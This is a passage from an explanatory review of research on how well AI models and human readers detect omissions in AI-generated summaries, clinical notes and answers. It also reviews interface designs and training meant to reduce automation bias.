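Fu and colleagues suspect that the design of these models is partly responsible. A language model interprets a text by comparing its pieces with one another, and a deleted line isn't there to compare with anything. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had cut a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help whatever the cause. Fox and colleagues point out that nobody can use this fix on a real document, because placing the marker requires already knowing where the gap is.

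These scores are weak evidence about current models. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only models from 2025 or earlier, but other researchers have since run similar tests. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the test from a written description and run it. The scores were about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 23.4 to 44.7 on code. The researchers were checking whether agents could reproduce published tests, not ranking models, so these scores don't show what the leading models can do.

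Newer models can also miss omissions when text is messy. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.2 a similar task with contracts, code and mathematics problems. The models generally became worse at finding missing lines when the researchers put stray spaces inside words, as software sometimes does when it converts a scanned page to text. Scores partly recovered when there was a space between every letter. The stray spaces lowered scores more for missing lines than for inserted ones.

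An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line in the original test without any AI. It would be useless for checking a summary, because a summary rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out. Checking a summary requires recognizing a fact in different words and judging whether it belonged there.

### Asking whether a clinical note is complete

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released OmissionBench to test this harder task. It has 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one flaw. In 298 of the copies a fact is missing, and the other 202 have added or altered content. An AI "judge" reads a note alongside the transcript of the consultation.

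Fox and colleagues compared eight designs for a judge based on a GPT model. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no, others gave a score out of ten, and the researchers asked each judge either once or eight times. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the sound note, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

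The bottom of that range is a little unfair, because half of the designs did not include an instruction to look for omissions. The four that did scored 0.54 to 0.63. The judges also had to answer without reasoning through the problem first. On a subset of the notes, letting one of them reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the judges' scores on added or altered content.

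Rewording the judge's instructions helped only a little. Fox and colleagues tested a judge from their own commercial product, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, and the judge then flagged 13.1% of incomplete notes. Also adding an instruction to report omissions raised that share to 25.6% without causing more false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes.

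### Checking one fact at a time

The judges did better when they had particular facts to look for. Fox and colleagues built a program that works in four steps:

1. An AI model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A judge decides, for each fact, whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all.
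4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because an average would hide omissions. Each note had about 38 facts to check, so notes with an omission still covered 92.9% of the facts on average, compared with 95.3% for complete notes.

The other method uses a single prompt that tells one model to list the facts and check each one itself, and allows it to reason at length. A program produced this prompt by repeatedly rewriting and testing prompts. The table compares both methods with two of the ordinary judges, and the last column converts their results into d′.

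| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge giving a score out of ten, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Judge answering yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Four-step program | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The yes-or-no judge flagged the most incomplete notes, but only because it flagged so many notes, both complete and incomplete. The two fact-checking methods were about equally good at telling incomplete notes from complete ones, and both were much better at it than the judge. The single prompt caught more omissions mainly because it flagged notes more readily.

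Even so, the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes, and the four-step program missed three-quarters. Both did better on omissions graded as critical, with the prompt catching 58.9% and the program 39.7%. The prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the program 45 cents, but the program names the missing fact. The prompt gives only a low score, so a doctor who trusts the score still has to search the whole note.

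Giving a judge a list of facts to look for improved its result on omissions, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact improved it more. On a subset of the notes, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, and its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A similar list with a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Both methods almost always missed omissions when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else. Of 57 such cases, the four-step program flagged none and the prompt flagged four. They would probably miss an allergy that was left off the allergy list but mentioned in the patient's history. The program is also poor at catching invented content, because adding content doesn't reduce the number of facts a note covers. A hospital using it would need a separate check for invented content.

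The results changed considerably on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. Without adjustment, the program flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, because the panel that had checked the notes was very strict about confirming errors. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital therefore can't rely on a threshold that worked elsewhere.

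Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools and designed the four-step program, so they have an interest in showing that simpler checks fail. They have published the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judgments, so others can test that conclusion. They describe their best results as an improvement, not a solution, which is fair because the method misses most incomplete notes.

### Highlighting what a summary left out

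A program that catches only some omissions can still help a person who is looking for them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that leaves an AI summary as it is and highlights sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. It works as follows:

1. A strong AI model, GPT-5, labels every sentence in a set of example documents. It decides whether the sentence is important, using a summary written by a person as a guide, and whether the AI summary covers it. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as an omission.
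2. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. Averaging the ratings gives an importance score and an absence score, each between 0 and 1.
3. The system tries out pairs of thresholds on the labeled examples. It starts with the pair that would show the reader every sentence and moves toward stricter ones. For each pair, it tests whether the average share of omissions hidden from the reader is below a chosen limit, such as 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails the test.
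4. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that shows the fewest sentences.
5. In a new document, it highlights the sentences that reach both thresholds.

Suppose the source includes a sentence about the patient taking ibuprofen every day. If GPT-5 mini rates it "essential" four times and "relevant" once, its importance score is 0.9, because "essential" counts as 1 and "relevant" as 0.5. If all five coverage ratings mark it as missing from the summary, its absence score is 1. With thresholds of 0.6 for importance and 0.7 for absence, the reader would see the sentence.

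The system has to set the two thresholds together because either one can hide an omission that passes the other. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested threshold for absence, the average share of hidden omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on document type. When they set both together, it was between 2.0% and 10.4%.

CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average share of omissions it hides is no more than 15%. If a hospital repeated the process with many fresh sets of example documents, at most about one set in twenty would, by chance, produce thresholds that broke this limit.

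This guarantee is about the average document. A system that showed every omission in 90 documents and none in another ten would satisfy it, since the average share hidden would be 10%. In the collections of long documents, between 56% and 94% of documents had at least one omission that CARE didn't show. The guarantee also holds only if new documents resemble the examples, so a hospital would need to calibrate the system on its own records.

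The share of omissions that CARE hides also depends on who labels them. When two clinicians labeled a sample of 15 consultations themselves, CARE hid 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The second figure is above the 15% limit, but the sample is too small to estimate the true rate reliably.

CARE often has to highlight much of the source to stay within the limit. It highlighted 26% of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 29% for consultations, but 62% to 72% in three collections of longer documents. For one set of hospital records, this meant about 236 of 359 sentences, which may be too many to save a doctor much time over reading the whole record.

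Part of the problem is that the definition of an important omission is too broad. GPT-5 gave that label to 61% of the sentences in those hospital records, but the AI summaries were only about a tenth as long as the records. Even though many of the sentences repeat one another, no summary that short could have included everything labeled important. A stricter definition of what belongs in the summary would probably reduce the amount people have to read more than a better detector would.

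### Three clinicians and 75 reviews

Bedi and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, 37 with CARE's highlights and 38 without. The clinicians marked important source content missing from each summary, then edited the summary.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions CARE highlighted | – | 56.7% |
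| Omissions that either of them identified | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

In the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, an omission counts as identified if CARE highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored the highlight. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose by about ten percentage points, to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). But 60.3% could understate what they noticed, because some clinicians may not have bothered to mark a sentence that CARE had already highlighted.

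A better measure is how many omissions remained in the edited summaries, because the next doctor will read those. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so the check may have missed a difference, but the trial provides no good evidence that the highlights made the summaries more complete.

### Learning from old summaries

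CARE uses an AI model to judge the importance of every sentence, which takes a lot of computation for long records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a smaller model on summaries that doctors wrote before AI was in wide use. The training data show which sentences from a patient's record appeared in the doctor's summary, so the model learns to predict what a doctor would include. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one.

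The researchers compared OmitEHR with a similar system that used GPT-5 mini to judge importance. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions from each system for 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had made them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of OmitEHR's suggestions per summary as omissions, compared with 3.32 of the other system's. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 of OmitEHR's suggestions and 0.68 of the other system's. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much as the other system.

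Ten suggestions are much easier to review than 236 highlighted sentences. But Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because that would have required clinicians to read every record in full. It probably misses many, because it checks only the 100 sentences it picks, and on average those included only about half of the sentences labeled important in the study.

OmitEHR also picks up the habits of the doctors whose summaries it learned from. If they rarely mentioned painkillers that patients bought without a prescription, the model would tend to rank those painkillers as unimportant, and a summary that left out a patient's daily ibuprofen might pass the check. The clinicians could also have been too willing to confirm the model's suggestions. Each suggestion came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, and the researchers did not test whether the clinicians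 would reject sentences that were clearly not omissions.

OmitEHR introduces a way to choose which facts matter. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), published in the same month, takes a fact that someone has already chosen and tests whether a summary covers it, without looking for the fact in the summary.

Suppose a report says that nearly three-quarters of primary schools performed well. COVERAGE-TRACE changes this to "two-thirds" in the source but leaves the summary alone. It then measures how probable a language model finds the summary's wording given each version of the source:

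Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the summary mentions the three-quarters, the change should make the summary noticeably less probable, so Δ should be large; if it leaves the fact out, Δ should be small. Where possible, the method averages the results of several alterations.

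Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the chosen fact and one without. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four language models, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities. A simpler version of the method, which uses one alteration, scored only 0.591 to 0.624 after the researchers subtracted that effect. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the exact wording, not from whether the summary covers the fact.

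The two methods could work together, with OmitEHR choosing the facts and COVERAGE-TRACE checking them. For now, OmitEHR is closer to practical use, because clinicians have confirmed some of what it finds in real patients' records. COVERAGE-TRACE has only been tested on omissions the researchers created, and it needs word probabilities that some commercial models don't provide.

### When there is no source to check against

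All of these methods need a source to compare the text with, such as a transcript or a patient's record. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested what AI can find without one. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting key passages, then had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them using only the altered papers.

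The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the researchers' advance plan and a statement that they had reported all their measures. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful human reviewer might have asked about the missing information.

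Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so readers can't tell what share of the omissions the systems found together. Litvak used an AI model to determine whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and an author would have to read all of them to find the 71 that matched planted errors.

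Psychology papers at least follow conventions about what to report, so a reviewer has some idea of what should be there. For the woman taking ibuprofen, a program could check whether the chatbot's reply covers the warnings in the official leaflet for sertraline. But many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to move abroad for a job, have neither a convention nor a source to check the answer against. A second model could list things to consider, but it may leave out the same ones that the chatbot did.

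Even when there is a source to check against, readers may look only where the software points, which would be a form of automation bias. The lack of a flag is often only weak evidence that nothing is missing. In the census of AI scribes, 15.4% of notes had a confirmed omission. If Fox and colleagues' four-step program performed as well on those notes as it did on their benchmark, a note it didn't flag would still have about a 12% chance of containing an omission.

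The clinicians in the CARE trial seem to have kept looking for omissions that the software didn't highlight. CARE missed 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians found about half of those. Without CARE, they found roughly the same share of all omissions. The comparison is loose, because the omissions that CARE missed may have been easier for people to spot. The clinicians also had instructions to look for missing content, whereas a busy doctor has more reason to check only the highlighted sentences.

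## Which interfaces keep people looking for gaps?

The way a program displays an answer can help readers notice what is missing, even when the program can't find the gap itself. It could ask readers what they expect before showing the answer, or show several answers side by side. The main experiments on such designs mostly measured whether people accepted wrong answers, how many arguments they covered or how far they browsed, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people notice omissions.

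### Two job offers

Suppose an accountant has two job offers. Job A pays $92,000 a year and job B pays $87,000. She pastes both offer letters into a chatbot and asks which is better. It compares the salaries, commutes and chances of promotion, and recommends job A. Everything it writes is true, but it leaves out three things:

- The employer in job A would add 2% of her salary to her retirement account, and the employer in job B would add 8%.
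- Health insurance would cost her $4,800 a year in job A and $1,200 in job B.
- The contract for job A, which nobody has sent her yet, requires weekend work for three months a year.

The table ignores taxes and shows how much better each job looks after she learns what each display reveals.

| Display | Missing facts it reveals | Better-paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | None | A, by $5,000 |
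| List made first: she writes "salary, commute, retirement" before reading | Retirement contributions | B, by $120 |
| Side by side: she sees three chatbots' answers, one of which mentions insurance | Insurance costs | A, by $1,400 |
| List made first, then side by side | Both | B, by $3,720 |

Her list reveals the first gap because she already knew that retirement contributions matter. The side-by-side display reveals a cost she hadn't thought of, but only because one chatbot happened to mention it. Neither method reveals the weekend work, because she and the chatbots hadn't seen the contract. A line on the screen saying "This comparison uses the offer letters but not the contracts" would give her a reason to ask for them.

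### Thinking before the answer appears

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, using a simulated AI. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested a swap. For a quarter of the meals, its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing a different one.

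This is close to a planted-omission test, because the AI's list left out a crucial item that people could see in the photograph. But the AI also made a wrong suggestion, so people who followed it also made a commission error.

One forcing design had people answer first, then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of answers in which people identified the right ingredient to remove.

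| Design | All meals | Meals where the AI missed the main ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs combined | 57% | 27% |

When the AI missed the main ingredient, people were more than three times as likely to succeed if the interface forced them to think, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In one of the three forcing designs, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so about half of them should have been right at first. The three designs didn't differ significantly, which suggests that many of these people gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

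The forcing designs probably also made people a little less accurate when the AI was right. Accuracy rose 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI missed the main ingredient but barely changed overall, which implies a loss of roughly five points on the rest. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI missed the main ingredient on fewer than about one meal in five. This estimate is rough and treats every mistake as equally harmful, but it is a reason not to use these designs on every question.

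*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters if people think before or after getting AI help, using a real language model, GPT-4o. The study asked 393 people to imagine serving on a city council. A company had polluted the city's water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. The researchers randomly varied when participants could discuss the documents with a chatbot, then counted how many valid arguments from a prepared list appeared in each essay.

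| When the chatbot was available | Arguments, 10 minutes | Arguments, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Throughout | 3.26 | 4.42 |
| Final third of the time | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| Never | 3.03 | 5.12 |

With 30 minutes, people who started alone covered slightly more arguments, but no two groups differed significantly. With 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did worst, and many of them said they couldn't make good use of it in the time left. So thinking first seems to require enough time both to think and to use the AI.

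This experiment measured how much people covered in their own writing, not whether they noticed gaps in the chatbot's answers. Its closest measure of noticing gaps is the number of arguments in each essay that the chatbot hadn't mentioned. Essays by people who got the chatbot last included 1.8 more such arguments with 30 minutes than with 10. For people who had it in the first third, the increase was 0.28, although the chatbot had given both groups a similar number of arguments.

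The chatbot also helped people fill gaps in their own drafts. Eight people in the 30-minute group with late access had argued only against the company's offer. In the final phase, they added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favor that the chatbot had also given. A person who makes a list first can therefore compare it with the AI's answer to find what is missing from each.

### Checklists

A checklist can include things that a reader wouldn't think to look for. The accountant might never think of insurance, but a careers service could put it on a list of things to compare in any job offer.

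Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that aids used at the moment of decision, such as checklists and deliberate pauses, improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about common biases. That research measured whether diagnoses were correct. The car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people notice omissions. Students who saw a longer list of features were more critical of a short description, but they weren't asked to name what was missing.

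How people use a checklist probably also matters. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested did better when they had to mark each item as present or absent, and people may too. Someone who only glances at a list can still decide that the answer "covers everything".

The main objection to a checklist is that it can hide whatever it doesn't list, as the shortened diagram did in the fault-tree study. It could improve the overall catch rate while making people worse at noticing unusual gaps that nobody thought to list. Suppose a set of answers has ten important omissions, eight of which are on the checklist. Without the checklist, a reader finds three of those eight and one of the other two. With it, the reader finds all eight but neither of the other two, so the catch rate doubles from 40% to 80% even though the reader has become worse at finding unlisted omissions.

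Adding an "anything else" line to the checklist may not solve this, because a similar line did little to help people in the fault-tree study. Having people write their own list before they see the checklist would probably work better. Researchers could test this by planting some omissions that the checklist covers and some that it doesn't, then reporting the two catch rates separately.

### Answers side by side

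A side-by-side display shows an omission as a difference between two texts, so a reader can notice it without expecting it. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *WeAudit* (2025), in which people looked for harmful biases in AI-generated images. When they compared one set of images with another, they often discovered harms they had overlooked. *Seeing Twice* (2025) examines, with 15 users, whether a similar display of several models' output helps people spot details they would miss in one model's output.

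Noticing a bias is fairly similar to noticing an omission. A user might see nothing odd in four pictures of surgeons until a second set includes women. But people can compare pictures at a glance, whereas the accountant would have to read three long answers to find the one sentence about insurance. A table with a row for each topic and a column for each answer would help, because an omission would leave a blank cell. However, the table itself would have an omission if the software that builds it missed a topic.

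*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured how accurate people's decisions were on three prediction tasks when they had advice from a panel of one, three or five AI advisers. Accuracy was about 74% with three advisers and 71% with one on a task about income, and about 68% with three and 64% with one on a task about dating. Panel size made no significant difference on a task about criminal reoffending. In most conditions, people became more confident after receiving advice, whatever the number of advisers.

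These gains are modest, and they concern choices between given options. Extra answers could help the accountant more with omissions, since only one of them has to mention insurance. But if all three answers leave insurance out, she may take their agreement as a sign that nothing is missing. Popular chatbots often give similar answers, so showing different kinds of sources, such as a chatbot and a careers guide, is probably safer than showing three chatbots.

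### Stating what an answer lacks

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. A more informative interface would state what the system didn't search or didn't know. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh and colleagues observe that chatbots rarely present their answers as open to dispute, and often end by suggesting several next steps. A designer could use that space to tell the woman asking about sertraline, "I haven't checked for interactions with ibuprofen."

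A vague warning may not help much. One version of the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this did not do significantly better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. People can tell from a low percentage that something may be wrong, but not that the rice is missing from the list. Enke's one-line hint did help, but people in that experiment could infer what was hidden.

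Software can reliably record which pages it opened, which files it received and the date its information ends, but it can't easily report a fact it never considered. If a chatbot lists three limits of its answer, a reader may assume there are no others.

Source links raise a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues argue that references can make people think the system has already done the checking. They don't test this, but it is plausible because people seldom open the links. A person who sees eight links and opens none might trust an incomplete answer more than the same answer without links. Displaying the relevant passage next to the claim would spare people a click, but they would still see only what the system cited.

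### A score for completeness

An interface could also estimate how much of the available information a person has seen. Khanna (*Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, 2025) built a search site that does this and tested it on 876 Americans, who spent 30 minutes researching five political topics, including immigration, abortion and gun laws. Everyone got results in Google's order, but a randomly chosen half also saw a completeness score.

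To calculate the score, the software converts the text of each search result into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It adds up the vectors of the results seen so far and compares the direction of that total with the direction of the total for all results:

completeness after n results = cos(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, C)

Here r₁ is the vector for the first result, and C is a weighted total of all the results the search returned. The score reaches 1, or 100%, when the two totals point in the same direction.

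When people could see the score, the lowest-ranked result they clicked on was about six places further down the list, though they didn't click on significantly more results overall. They also became less resistant to facts that conflict with their beliefs, by 0.21 standard deviations on a questionnaire, but their overall open-mindedness didn't change significantly. The score therefore led people to look further down the page, where a missing fact might be, but the experiment didn't test whether they found any. Because everyone searched for the same length of time, it also doesn't show how much time using the score would add.

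The formula also has a serious weakness as a guide to omissions. Suppose a search about sertraline returns 100 equally weighted pages. Of these, 99 discuss common side effects and one discusses ibuprofen, and the vectors for the two subjects are at right angles. After reading ten pages about side effects, the woman would see a score of

99 / √(99² + 1²) ≈ 0.99995

or more than 99.99%, without having seen the only page that mentions her risk. The score measures how well the pages she has read represent the whole collection, so a rare fact hardly affects it, however important that fact is. She might even stop searching because the score is so high. A display such as "6 of 8 standard topics covered; missing: interactions, when to call a doctor" would be more useful because it names the gaps, though it would have the same limits as any checklist.

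### Prompts that raise objections

An interface can ask people to challenge an AI answer instead of telling them what is missing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth was given neither task.

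Three of the five plans had a planted error. One included a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. The researchers analyzed the three types of error together when they compared the prompts, so the results don't show whether either prompt helped people notice the missing step.

People who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who were asked "what if", but neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. The researchers conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their results are too inconsistent to show that it is better than no prompt.

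Both prompts are also weak at revealing omissions because they only cover steps in the plan, so users can't pick a missing step from the menu and question its assumptions. A better prompt might be "Which step would you have expected that isn't here?" Questions about assumptions can still lead people to gaps indirectly. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant realized that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. Others went back to source documents they had barely looked at.

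In *PAUSE*, Alam (2026) is more optimistic about structured prompts, citing Drosos and colleagues' work on "provocations" as part of the evidence that such prompts can reduce cognitive offloading. But people who offload less may still miss omissions if the prompts direct their effort to what the answer already includes.

### Will people put up with it?

In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs, which slowed them down, as more complex than an ordinary AI suggestion (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but didn't like them significantly less on average. The people who most liked or trusted the version they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong.

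User ratings are a poor guide to which design works. People reviewing AI plans considered the two prompts together more helpful than either one alone, yet the combination did not make their feedback significantly more accurate. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of when they had the chatbot. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick one that feels thorough but does little to help people notice what is missing.

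Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped both people who enjoy mental effort and those who enjoy it less to identify the ingredient that the AI had missed. Success rose from 8% to 29% among people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort, and from 9% to 26% among those who scored lower. On the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only the high scorers. This gives some support to the worry that these designs mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, but the worry is weaker for the part of the task that most resembles noticing an omission.

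Participants in these experiments may also be more patient than ordinary users. People who were asked about assumptions in an AI plan examined more steps than they had to, but they were paid and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Each of the experiments by Buçinca, Zhi, Khanna, and Ghosh and Sarkar lasted a single session of about an hour or less, so the results don't show whether any of these designs would still work after a month. An office worker who sees the same prompt twenty times a day may learn to click through it without reading.

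As AI answers improve, these interfaces also take up more time for each extra omission people catch. Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers have an important omission, and a 30-second wait raises the catch rate by 19 percentage points, the gain from the forcing designs in the meal experiment. People would then catch one extra omission for every 132 answers, after about 66 minutes of waiting. That is worthwhile if the omission could put someone in the hospital, but not if it concerns a restaurant's opening hours. An interface could therefore use delays and prompts only for questions about subjects such as medicines, contracts and large sums of money.

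## Which training, of people and of models, preserves scrutiny?

Delays and prompts take up time on every answer. Training people could avoid this, because someone who has learned to look for gaps can do it without an interface that interrupts them. Developers can also train models to produce answers that have fewer gaps or that note what they don't cover.

### Telling people about automation bias

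After finding that students missed events their monitoring aid didn't announce, Skitka tested several remedies on the same flight task. This time 144 students took part, 96 in pairs and 48 alone. During four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and made six wrong recommendations.

In the two-person crews, the co-pilot helped to watch the map and gauges while working through a set of multiplication problems. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. Skitka also gave each crew one of three kinds of training:

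- Some learned that they could check recommendations against the map and gauges.
- Some learned that they must check them.
- Some learned that they must check them, and also that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. Skitka explained omission errors and commission errors to these crews and told them how to avoid both.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. The co-pilot, the training and the "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to how many they missed. Training about automation bias did reduce commission errors, in which crews follow a wrong recommendation. Crews with that training followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.31 for crews who had learned that they must check and 3.84 for crews who had learned only that they could check.

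The "Verify" prompt appeared only next to a recommendation, so it could hardly have helped people notice unannounced events. A chatbot that puts "check this" beside each claim would likewise do little to help users notice what it left out.

The training's failure is harder to explain, since crews were told to watch the instruments even when the aid announced nothing. One likely reason is that when the aid doesn't announce an event, nothing on the screen reminds people of what they have learned, as a recommendation would. The study also had only about 32 crews in each training group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a reduction of half an event. Because the co-pilots had arithmetic to do, the result doesn't show that a second reviewer with no other work would be useless.

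Some training has reduced omission errors considerably. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate" rather than "reduce".

### Letting people experience a failure

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves.

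During training, half the students worked with an aid that detected all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two, and the researchers gave feedback after each practice unit to make sure students knew about the misses. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed another.

| | Warned, and had experienced misses in training | Only warned |
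|---|---|---|
| Made an omission error at the aid's first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Made an omission error at the aid's second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |

The warning alone left four in five students unprepared for the first miss. Students who had experienced misses looked at more readings when the aid was silent, so they seem to have searched better and not just become more suspicious. But the researchers did not count false alarms, and that count would have settled the question. They also studied only 23 students and tested them in the same session as the training.

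The groups did about equally well at the second miss, apparently because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. In the simulation, a missed fault eventually pushes the readings far out of range. But a patient who gets an incomplete answer from a chatbot may never find out, so she can't count on learning from the first failure. Training that reveals failures may therefore matter more for readers of AI answers than it did for these students.

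The benefit did not extend to a kind of failure the students hadn't met. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of them followed it, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the same limit when students were trained with wrong diagnoses. Students who had this training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found that they did not check the system more when the aid raised no alarm.

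Courses that teach people about AI's mistakes through invented court cases and wrong dates may help them catch false statements without making them more likely to notice what an answer lacks. Bahner and colleagues think it is partly good that learning is this specific, because an aid with unreliable alarms can still give reliable diagnoses. They recommend that training include failures of every function people will rely on.

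Seeing one wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow another for at least a couple of hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulation. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start, then a run of correct ones, then another wrong one. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had seen only correct diagnoses until then.

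Some of the students worked for two hours before the final failure. During that time, those who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not shrink significantly, even though the first group's trust in the aid partly recovered. The experiment measured responses to wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether people keep looking for unannounced faults for as long as they keep checking diagnoses.

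Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. They would still have earned full marks in training that scores only whether people complete their checks.

A pharmacy school could adapt this approach to omissions. Students would read AI-written patient leaflets, some complete and some with planted omissions. They would name anything missing and then see the answer. The omissions should vary, because practice with missing drug interactions may not help students notice a missing dose limit for people with kidney disease. The final test should include a kind of omission the students have never practiced on, and complete leaflets to measure false alarms. A second test a few months later would show whether the skill had lasted.

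### Courses, checking routines and practice without AI

A typical AI-literacy course explains how chatbots work and warns that they make mistakes. This resembles the warning Bahner's students got and the training Skitka's crews got, which is a reason to doubt it would help much with omissions. The comparison is imperfect because those participants were watching instruments and had only brief instruction. A longer course might do better, especially if it included practice on incomplete answers.

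An evaluation of such a course should count false alarms as well as correct catches, because the course could make people more suspicious without making them better at telling when something is missing.

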